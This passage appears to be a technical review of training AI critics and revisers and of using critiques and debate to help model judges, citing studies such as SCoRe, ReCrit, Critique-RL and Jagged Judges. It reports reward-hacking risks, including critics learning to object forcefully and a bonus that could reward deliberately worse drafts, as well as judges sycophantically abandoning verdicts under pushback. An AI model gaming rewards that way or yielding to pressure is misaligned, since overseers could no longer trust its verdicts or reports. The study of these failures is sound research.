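A developer can also train the critic. An obvious approach is to reward it when the revised answer is correct, since the critic's purpose is to produce correct answers. But the behavior this reward encourages depends on the reviser.

Let $q$ be the chance that the draft is wrong, given everything the critic has noticed. If the critic stays silent, the draft stands and is correct with chance $1-q$. If it objects, a wrong draft becomes correct with chance $f$ and a correct draft becomes wrong with chance $b$. The final answer is then correct with chance $(1-q)(1-b) + qf$. Objecting is better when

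$$qf > (1-q)b \qquad \text{or, equivalently,} \qquad q > \frac{b}{b+f}$$

Both $f$ and $b$ include the reviser's decision to accept or ignore the objection.

The compliant reviser in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts accepted 90% of all critiques. When it accepted one, it repaired half of the wrong drafts and spoiled 60% of the correct ones. That gives $f = 0.45$ and $b = 0.54$, so the critic should object only when the draft is more than 55% likely to be wrong. But only a quarter of the drafts the critic flagged were wrong, so it would earn the most reward by never objecting.

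If the reviser accepted only 15% of unsound objections and still accepted 90% of sound ones, the threshold would drop to 17%, and the same critic should raise its objection. A critic can raise more objections when the reviser is good at rejecting unsound ones.

Now suppose the reviser is stubborn and accepts 10% of all objections. Both $f$ and $b$ shrink by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 55%, but the critic gains much less by objecting. If a draft is 80% likely to be wrong, an objection raises the chance of a correct final answer by 25 percentage points with the compliant reviser and by less than 3 with the stubborn one. If forceful wording raised acceptance from 10% to 90%, it would multiply the critic's gain by nine without improving its reasons. The critic therefore earns the most reward by objecting only when an error is likely, and then as forcefully as possible. A critic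 trained this way would be dangerous if a developer later paired it with a compliant reviser.

### Rewarding the critic's own judgement

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on school arithmetic while keeping the reviser unchanged. When they rewarded the critic for correct revised answers, it became too conservative. Its critiques spoiled fewer correct answers but repaired only a few more wrong ones. The same happened when they subtracted the draft's score from the reward. This fits the derivation. The critic can't change the draft, so subtracting the draft's score doesn't change which critique earns the most reward.

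A different reward made the critic too aggressive. The critic received 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a correct answer kept and 0 otherwise. Spoiling a correct draft therefore reduced its reward by only 0.2, which lowers the threshold to $0.2b/(0.2b+f)$. With the compliant reviser above, the threshold would fall from 55% to 19%.

Xi and colleagues' solution is to train the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards it for correctly judging whether the draft is right, regardless of what the reviser does. The second rewards it for a correct revision, plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of mathematics problems, in percent.

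| Critic | MATH: final accuracy | MATH: correct verdicts | AQuA: final accuracy | AQuA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Rewarded by revisions (CTRL) | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Two stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

Rewarding verdicts gives the critic a training signal even if the reviser ignores its critiques, and doesn't reward it for being forceful. But a critic that maximises correct verdicts should object whenever an error is more than 50% likely. That policy is best for the pipeline only if $b$ and $f$ are equal, which is a reason to reward revisions as well. The first stage may not be essential, since dropping it lowered final accuracy by only 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA, though the second stage still rewarded verdicts in that test.

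Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained a critic without using a reviser. They rewarded the critic, ToolRM, for choosing the better of two attempts to call a software tool. A program had identified the better attempt by comparing both with a reference call. An earlier critic, which they trained to score single attempts, learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the attempts.

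ToolRM's critiques raised accuracy on 823 tool-use tasks by 11.4 points over using no critic. An untrained critic raised it by 9.4 points, so training added 2.0 points, or about 16 tasks. Training also cut the critic's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111. Li and colleagues report net accuracy here, so a builder would still need to count how many correct calls the critiques made wrong.

Ignoring the reviser is a problem because a critique that helps one model may be useless to another. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated higher, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger revisers made much better use of the same critiques.

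They therefore had a judge read the draft, critique and revision together and score whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic that had not been. Results improved further when they retrained the critic as the reviser changed, and the reviser's writing score rose from 72.3 to 76.7. They made training pairs only from revisions that compared well with their drafts. Rewarding critiques that the reviser follows could further encourage forceful criticism, so the method depends heavily on whether the judge can recognise an invented weakness.

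### Models that learn to leave their drafts alone

Training a model directly to revise its answers can produce one that hardly changes them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and then look for possible errors in its solutions. They compared several kinds of fine-tuning with their method, SCoRe. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

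| Training | Draft accuracy | Revision accuracy | Useful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful repairs and kept correct answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers and kept correct answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
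| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful repairs learned to change answers but not when to change them. Adding examples in which the answer was kept reduced the harmful changes, but with paired answers, the model also stopped making any repairs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. A model can score equally well on the training problems by improving a poor first answer or by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone. Learning to leave answers alone is easier, but it doesn't help when the model gets a new problem wrong. A further problem with fine-tuning on a fixed collection of errors was that the model got better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting its own, which changed as it learned.

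SCoRe trains the model in two stages on first answers it generates during training. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first answers. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness, which is positive when the model fixes a wrong answer and negative when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

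SCoRe improved the change in accuracy from draft to revision by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Most of that gain, 14.4 points, came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and the other 1.2 came from it correcting more wrong answers. A model that never changed an answer would have scored zero, a gain of 11.2 points. After SCoRe training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong drafts, compared with 9.7% before, so it had learned more than to keep its first answers.

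The bonus could also reward a model for writing worse drafts. If a correct answer earns 1 on each attempt and the bonus is $\alpha$ times the change, two correct answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns $1 + \alpha$. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, so a deliberate mistake would earn more if training credits the first attempt with the whole sum. Their mathematics results show no sign of this, since draft accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Draft accuracy is still worth monitoring when using such a bonus.

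SCoRe may not work on small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that the method's first stage collapsed and the reward fell to zero. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini. The paper suggests the small model had too little ability to correct itself for the training to build on.

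### Rewarding the type of change

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on science questions. After its first answer, the model received a message that disputed the answer, praised it or neutrally requested a check. The message gave no hint of the right answer, and the researchers varied its attitude so that the model couldn't rely on tone. The model received a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a correct one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1.0 for changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

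An ordinary reward for the final answer also favours repairing a wrong draft and keeping a correct one. But this kind of training compares several attempts at the same question, and the ordinary reward gives equal credit to an attempt that started correct and one that repaired an error. Xu and colleagues' reward distinguishes the two. It also favours some caution, because the outcome of a revision counts for more when the draft is correct (1.6) than when it is wrong (1.1).

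The table shows their average results for the 9-billion-parameter model, converted into repair and harm rates, in percent. Each row adds something to the row above.

| Addition | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.1 | 5.9 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 7.1 | 8.3 | 45.0 |
| Reward by type of change | 13.9 | 7.3 | 50.1 |
| Tuned weights | 13.5 | 4.7 | 51.2 |
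| More weight on the revision | 15.2 | 3.6 | 53.0 |
| Separate model to settle the answer | 25.4 | 9.8 | 55.6 |

Rewarding the final answer made the model change more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Rewarding the type of change nearly doubled repairs and slightly reduced harm, and the next two additions reduced harm further. This is good evidence that training can make a model better at choosing which answers to change, not just more or less willing to change them.

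The last row is less encouraging because some of the separate model's gain may come from another attempt at the question, since it reads the answers from the conversation and reasons briefly before choosing one. The model also nearly tripled the share of correct drafts that ended up wrong. Adding it lowers the pipeline's break-even point, the draft accuracy above which the pipeline would do more harm than good, from about 81% to about 72%. The model helped here because fewer than half the drafts were correct.

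Raising ReCrit's penalty for keeping a wrong answer from zero to 0.1 increased repairs, but at 0.4 repairs fell sharply and harmful flips rose, perhaps because the model was changing answers to questions it couldn't solve. The messages challenging its answers never contained an argument, so ReCrit trains a model to recheck its work when someone questions it. A builder would need a separate test of how the model handles a persuasive but false critique.

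### Keeping the edits that most critiques support

Training can't remove all of a critic's mistakes, but voting can remove some of the remaining ones if they vary from one critique to the next. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic for Chinese grammar correction, a task in which a reviser can easily change text that was already right. They kept a training critique only if a reviser that followed it produced exactly the reference sentence. For sentences that were already correct, they used a fixed message saying so, which gave the critic examples of when not to object.

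When the critic is in use, it writes several critiques of the same draft, and the reviser writes a separate revision from each. The final text includes only the edits that appear in more than half of the revisions. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the reviser. Precision is the share of its edits that were correct, recall is the share of needed edits that it made, and the combined score gives more weight to precision.

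| Feedback | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 11.5 | 19.0 |
| Untrained critic | 20.4 | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Trained critic, verdict only | 20.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| Trained critic, full critique | 47.6 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Four full critiques, majority of edits | 54.8 | 40.0 | 51.0 |

When the reviser was told only that its answer was incorrect, it made more of the needed edits, but its precision fell. One would expect this from a model that reacts to disagreement without knowing what is wrong. The full critiques helped a great deal, though partly by supplying knowledge of grammar that the reviser lacked. A reviser already fine-tuned on similar sentences gained only 2.0 points from one critique, and another 1.7 from voting over four.

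The vote works because it removes more bad edits than good ones. Suppose each critique has a 70% chance of leading to a particular good edit and a 30% chance of leading to a particular bad one. If the critiques are independent, at least three out of four will support the good edit 65% of the time and the bad one 8% of the time. Voting takes more computation, with the average output rising from 45 tokens with no critic to 294 with four critiques. A developer could use the same vote to clean up revisions before training on them, which would require the extra computation only once.

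Voting can't remove a mistake that the critic makes consistently. It also requires edits that a program can match exactly, which is easier for a sentence than for a proof that two revisers have reorganised differently. And it doesn't ensure that the critic will eventually stop calling for changes. For one sentence about technology and national security, the critic correctly identified a missing phrase, but its later critiques repeatedly called for replacing "a foundation for" with "a safeguard for" and then for changing it back, although both were acceptable.

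## Judges that hear criticism: critique-assisted review and debate

When a critique goes to a judge instead of a reviser, over-reacting to it will lead the judge to reject correct drafts (*false rejections*), and ignoring sound criticism will lead it to accept wrong ones (*false acceptances*). In training, false rejections withhold reward from good work, and false acceptances reward bad work.

### Choices in the design

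With a single critic, the judge reads the draft and one review of it. In a debate, the judge also hears the author's defence, or hears two debaters argue for different answers.

Debaters can be assigned a position or choose their own. A debater assigned to attack a draft has to object even if it would otherwise agree with it, so the objection alone gives the judge no evidence that the draft is wrong. An objection from a critic that is free to agree is evidence of an error, as long as the critic objects more often to wrong drafts than to correct ones. Assigned positions can also distort the comparison between debate and consultancy, because a consultant forced to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse is an artificially weak baseline.

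Rebuttals let an author answer a mistaken objection, but they also let it defend a wrong draft, and they use more computation. Finally, the builder can have the judge commit to a verdict before it hears the critic, which involves the trade-off between persuasion and attachment described earlier.

### Early results with human and model judges

The first studies gave model-written critiques to people. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and that larger models wrote better critiques but also gave answers that were harder to criticise. *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to program code, where model critics helped reviewers find bugs but also reported some that did not exist. A critic that reports more possible bugs will catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms, so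 how many it should report depends on how reliably the reviewer can dismiss false alarms.

Results for debate with model judges were mixed. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text under discussion. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In their review of this work, Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing on hidden evidence rather than from better checking. That kind of gain isn't available in many pipelines, because the judge already has the whole proof or program.

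### A critic's effect on five judges

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with no hidden information. One strong model served as both author and critic, and a weaker model served as judge. They tested three of these pairings on 976 programming-contest problems and two on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

The score averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. Compared with consultancy, debate significantly improved this score in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two.

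The researchers report errors as shares of all verdicts. On that measure, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairings, and false rejections changed by less than 3 points. The table converts false acceptances into shares of wrong answers and false rejections into shares of correct answers. The conversions are approximate because the runs covered slightly different sets of problems.

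| Author and critic / judge | Change in score | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy → debate | Correct answers rejected: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
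| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

This is good evidence that judges don't generally over-react to critics. If they did, adding a critic should have made them reject more correct answers, but it did not in any of the five pairings. Where debate failed, it was because judges kept accepting wrong answers.

The judges had few chances to over-react, however, because the critics in four of the pairings objected to only 1% to 5% of correct answers. The exception was Qwen3.5-35B, which objected to about 16% of them, or 106 answers. Its judge, Qwen3-4B, was the weakest in the study, but it rejected only 74 correct answers after the full debate, so it must have overruled at least 32 of those objections.

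Critics can also help by agreeing with correct answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle answers with no critic and no defence, it rejected about 35% of the correct ones. After it saw one review from Opus 4.6, it rejected about 1%. It also accepted slightly more wrong answers, but its overall error rate fell from 37% to 20%. An assigned opponent could not have helped in this way because it has to object.

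### Whether the judges checked the critic's claims

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The more obvious requirement, that a model be better at checking answers than at producing them, held in all five pairings, so it did not predict where debate would help.

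Claude Opus read judges' rulings and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program on an input. The table shows how often judges had checked for themselves when their verdict was correct, and how often each critic objected.

| Judge | Critic objects to wrong answers | Critic objects to correct answers | Judge checks, answer only | Judge checks, answer and one review |
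|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 5% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 4% | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 61% | 25% |

One programming task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program accepted any total of at least *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, for example, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge made up its own small test case, found that the program built a tree with the wrong total, and rejected the program.

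In another problem, the gpt-oss judge dismissed the critic's equally good objection that the program failed when *n* = 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for zero, and it accepted the wrong answer with 99% confidence. This is the opposite of over-reaction, but a judge that doesn't check critiques can make either error just as easily.

The accuracy figures alone can't show that the successful judges checked anything. A judge that always copied its critic's verdict would have made errors on 10.7% of the programs in the first pairing, compared with 12.1% for the real judge after a full debate. On the puzzles, copying would have produced error rates of 9% and 22%, compared with 8% and 19%. The evidence of checking therefore has to come from the transcript reviews. One model did all the reviews, including those of Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts, and no human checked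 a sample. The sharp drops for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B are harder to attribute to a quirk of the reviewer, since it used the same questions throughout.

A builder can tell whether a judge checks critiques or just copies the critic's verdict by looking at cases where the critic is wrong. If the critic rarely makes mistakes, the builder can mix in unsound critiques, as in the audit of revisers. The invented objections in this study suggest what those critiques should look like. In one, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. When the author pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge has to run the program, or trace it carefully, to reject that objection.

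### Rebuttals, prompts and stronger judges

The author's rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after a full debate as after a single review on 94% to 99% of problems. Rebuttals affected Qwen3-4B more. They made it more lenient, moving 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but its error rate hardly changed.

A single review also uses far fewer tokens than a full debate. With the larger Qwen models, it used about 31,000 per problem, compared with 60,000 for the debate. Elasky and colleagues measured only the verdicts, so rebuttals might still help train debaters.

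Extra computation did not explain the gain from a critic, because adding a second consultant did not produce the gain that an independent check did. On the programming problems, the researchers replaced the single consultant with two independent ones, who each wrote and defended an answer. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the score did not change significantly, and with Qwen3-4B it fell by 5.6 points.

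About half of the first pairing's 14-point gain depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and write its own test. Removing these and similar instructions raised the consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed the debate score, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. The instructions seem to have led the judge to invent faults. In one full debate, the author and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code already prevented. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it led to more unreadable verdicts, so builders need to test the prompt on their own judge.

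Debate also has a smaller advantage over consultancy when the judge is better. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller judge, debate scored 3.3 points higher than consultancy with the original prompt. With the simpler prompt, the difference was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 for both judges and both prompts, while consultancy scores rose towards that range.

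The same research group had earlier found a case where debate did serious harm. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The group blames faulty tasks. One task specified a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine, so a judge that accepted a program returning ten counted as mistaken. Elasky and colleagues found at least one such problem in 57% of the tasks, which makes the explanation plausible. But they ran their main comparison on other tasks, so it doesn't show whether repairing BigCodeBench would remove the effect.

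### Judges challenged after a verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested how models respond to repeated criticism after giving a verdict. Nine models judged whether responses were safe or toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. There were seven kinds of judgement, each made on both a two-way scale and a five-point scale, for a total of 14 tasks.

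After the judge gave its verdict, a challenger argued for the opposite one. In four scripted conditions, the challenger expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, cited an expert, or falsely claimed that several reviewers disagreed. A fifth condition mixed these, and in a sixth, another model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies for up to ten turns. A change on the five-point scale generally had to be at least two points to count.

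In the headline result, judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% against the adaptive challenger. The first range matches the lowest and highest task averages for two-way scales under false consensus, the strongest scripted challenge. Weaker challenges sometimes changed far fewer verdicts, as few as 2.2% for a counterargument on one safety task with a five-point scale. The second range appears to count a verdict as changed if any of three challengers succeeded. On average, about half of the verdicts had changed after ten turns of adaptive argument.

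These rates are still far higher than the models' ordinary inconsistency. When the researchers repeated the question, added irrelevant characters or swapped the order of two arguments, the models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most consistent model on repeated questions and changed only 2% of its verdicts there, changed 44% under sustained pressure.

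Reasoning may help models keep their verdicts under pressure. The three models that ran with reasoning, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and two Gemini 3 models, kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts, averaged over every kind of pressure. The other six kept 42% to 70%. Most of this comparison is between different companies' models, but the non-reasoning version of Grok-4.1 also kept fewer verdicts than the reasoning version, at 65%.

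The researchers chose difficult, borderline items for most tasks, which raised the rate of changed verdicts. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted challenges changed 12% to 20% of two-way verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the difficult items. The adaptive challenger changed about 70% on both.

### How bad the changes were

Five of the six datasets have known labels. On these, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the label, as did 70% with the adaptive challenger. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the models' sycophancy outweighs any accurate reassessment.

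Accuracy certainly fell on average. If a judge changes 30% of its two-way verdicts and 60% of those changes are harmful, its accuracy falls by 6 points. But the harmful share means little without the judge's initial accuracy, which is the harmful share we would expect if the judge flipped two-way verdicts at random.

Suppose 60% of a judge's verdict changes are harmful, meaning that they go from correct to wrong. If the judge started with 60% accuracy, it was equally likely to abandon a correct verdict and a wrong one. If it started at 80%, it was 2.7 times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict, so it did respond to something relevant. If it started at 50%, it was more likely to abandon a correct verdict. Borderline items probably lowered the models' initial accuracy, so there is a serious possibility that they changed verdicts without regard to correctness. *Jagged Judges* compares harmful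 changes with helpful ones but doesn't compare the harmful share with initial accuracy, so its conclusion about sycophancy is stronger than that share can support.

The rating scale affected when judges changed their verdicts and in which direction. After one expression of mild doubt, judges changed 14.0% of two-way verdicts but only 0.5% of five-point ones. After ten turns, those figures were 26.7% and 12.3%. Under false consensus, the rates for the two scales ended up almost equal.

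Changes on two-way scales leaned towards the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", while changes on five-point scales leaned towards the more permissive one. The researchers suggest that a judge can move to a permissive rating in small steps on a five-point scale but must change its verdict all at once on a two-way scale. The lean on two-way scales was much stronger on the political tasks, where 86% to 88% of changes were towards the stricter verdict, than on the other tasks, where 49% to 62% were. Starting verdicts may also explain part of the pattern, because a judge that first calls most items safe can mostly change only to "unsafe", whatever its leanings. A builder choosing between scales should therefore count false acceptances and false rejections separately on each.

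### Jury agreement as a warning sign

A builder can often predict which verdicts will be unstable without arguing with the judge. In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor was how many of the nine models agreed before any pressure was applied. Verdicts with larger majorities changed less often, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 in magnitude (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The direction was the same in all 84 combinations of task and type of pressure.

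Asking one model the same question repeatedly predicted less well, scoring 0.42, and swapping the order of two arguments scored 0.37. A builder with only one judge could still use either method. All three methods probably partly measure how difficult the item is. On one safety dataset, false consensus changed 37.0% of two-way verdicts when the human labellers had disagreed and 26.6% when they had been unanimous.

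A split jury is a reason to send the item to a person or look for more evidence. The split doesn't show which side is right, and more rounds of argument may favour whichever side keeps arguing. A unanimous jury can also be wrong, especially if its members tend to miss the same things.

### Why a critic can help a judge that gives in to pressure

The critics in the debate study were free to agree, so their objections were informative. The larger Qwen critic objected to 73% of wrong programs and 5% of correct ones. About 74% of all the programs were correct, but only 15% of the programs it objected to were. Given only these rates, a judge would be right to reject any program the critic objected to.

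The challenger in *Jagged Judges* objected to every verdict, right or wrong, so the judge could learn only from its arguments, not from the fact that it objected. A judge that takes any objection as a sign that something is probably wrong will do well with the Qwen critic and badly with the challenger. The two studies are therefore compatible even if the judges in both tend to defer to whoever objects.

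The settings differ in other ways too. The critic gave its review before the judge had ruled, and the judge could test the objection by tracing a program or comparing grids. The challenger spoke after the verdict and could repeat itself for ten turns, and a claim that a text sounds machine-written is much harder to test. Neither study varied these features separately, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from timing alone.

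On present evidence, the safest arrangement is to show the judge one independent review, from a critic that is free to agree, before it gives a verdict. A builder who also wants the judge's unaided opinion can get it in a separate conversation and compare the two verdicts. Keeping the conversations separate prevents the judge from defending its first verdict or being argued out of it. If the pipeline allows appeals, the rule against repeating an objection without new evidence should also apply to them, and a fresh judge should decide each one.

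### Debaters who grow surer and judges told to defer

A judge shouldn't rely on how confident the debaters sound. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy motions and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Exactly one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100%. Average confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%.

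Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Most of that rise came between the first and second speeches, after they had seen the opponent's opening and written a reply.

Differences in the task may explain why models in the latitude experiment instead lost too much confidence when an adviser disagreed. The debaters had a side to defend and had just written a speech for it. They were also predicting whether they would win, on motions with no right answer, rather than judging whether a claim was true. The result suggests that a model's reaction to opposition depends heavily on its role, so a builder can't assume that a model that gives in easily as a reviser will concede as a debater.

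Telling a judge how deferential to be may have little effect. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, gave judges one of eight prompts, from strongly independent to strongly agreeable. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and with some combinations of debaters it stayed around 86% to 87% on commonsense questions for all eight prompts. The researchers conclude that the choice of prompt is not critical.

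Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge here, because the judge had to pick one of the debaters' answers and had nothing to decide when they agreed. When two debaters started with different answers and at least one was right, the system still ended with a wrong answer 36% to 46% of the time under an ordinary judge, compared with 50% for a coin toss between a right first answer and a wrong one. Judges that failed this way more often also echoed the debaters more, according to ratings by GPT-5-mini (correlation 0.64). Difficult questions could cause both, so this doesn't show that deference caused the errors. It does suggest measuring what the judge does on disputed questions instead of trusting the instruction in its prompt.

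### Whether weak models can judge critiques

Debate would be more useful for oversight if a weak judge could reliably rule on one specific claim about work it couldn't have produced. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote mathematics questions for one another and criticised the answers. Other models ruled on each critique, and a person with a postgraduate degree in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where the models were not unanimous.

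Replacing the people with weak models barely changed the ranking of the eight models, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. The researchers also used GPT-5.4's judgments in place of ground truth. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of the critiques, depending on which model wrote them, even though the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

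The numbers of valid and invalid critiques greatly weaken the evidence about judges. Critics claimed an error in 618 answers. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 of these claims and rejected 10, and people decided another 44. (These three counts, as given in the paper, add up to 620.) If the weak models replaced only the human rulings, they affected a few dozen of the 1,897 results behind the ranking, too few to change it much.

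The critics had also checked and revised their own critiques up to five times before submitting them, which probably removed many bad ones. This is sensible in a pipeline, but it leaves few unsound critiques to test a judge on. A judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have matched 566 of the 576 unanimous rulings, or 98%. The same judge would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of sound and unsound critiques.
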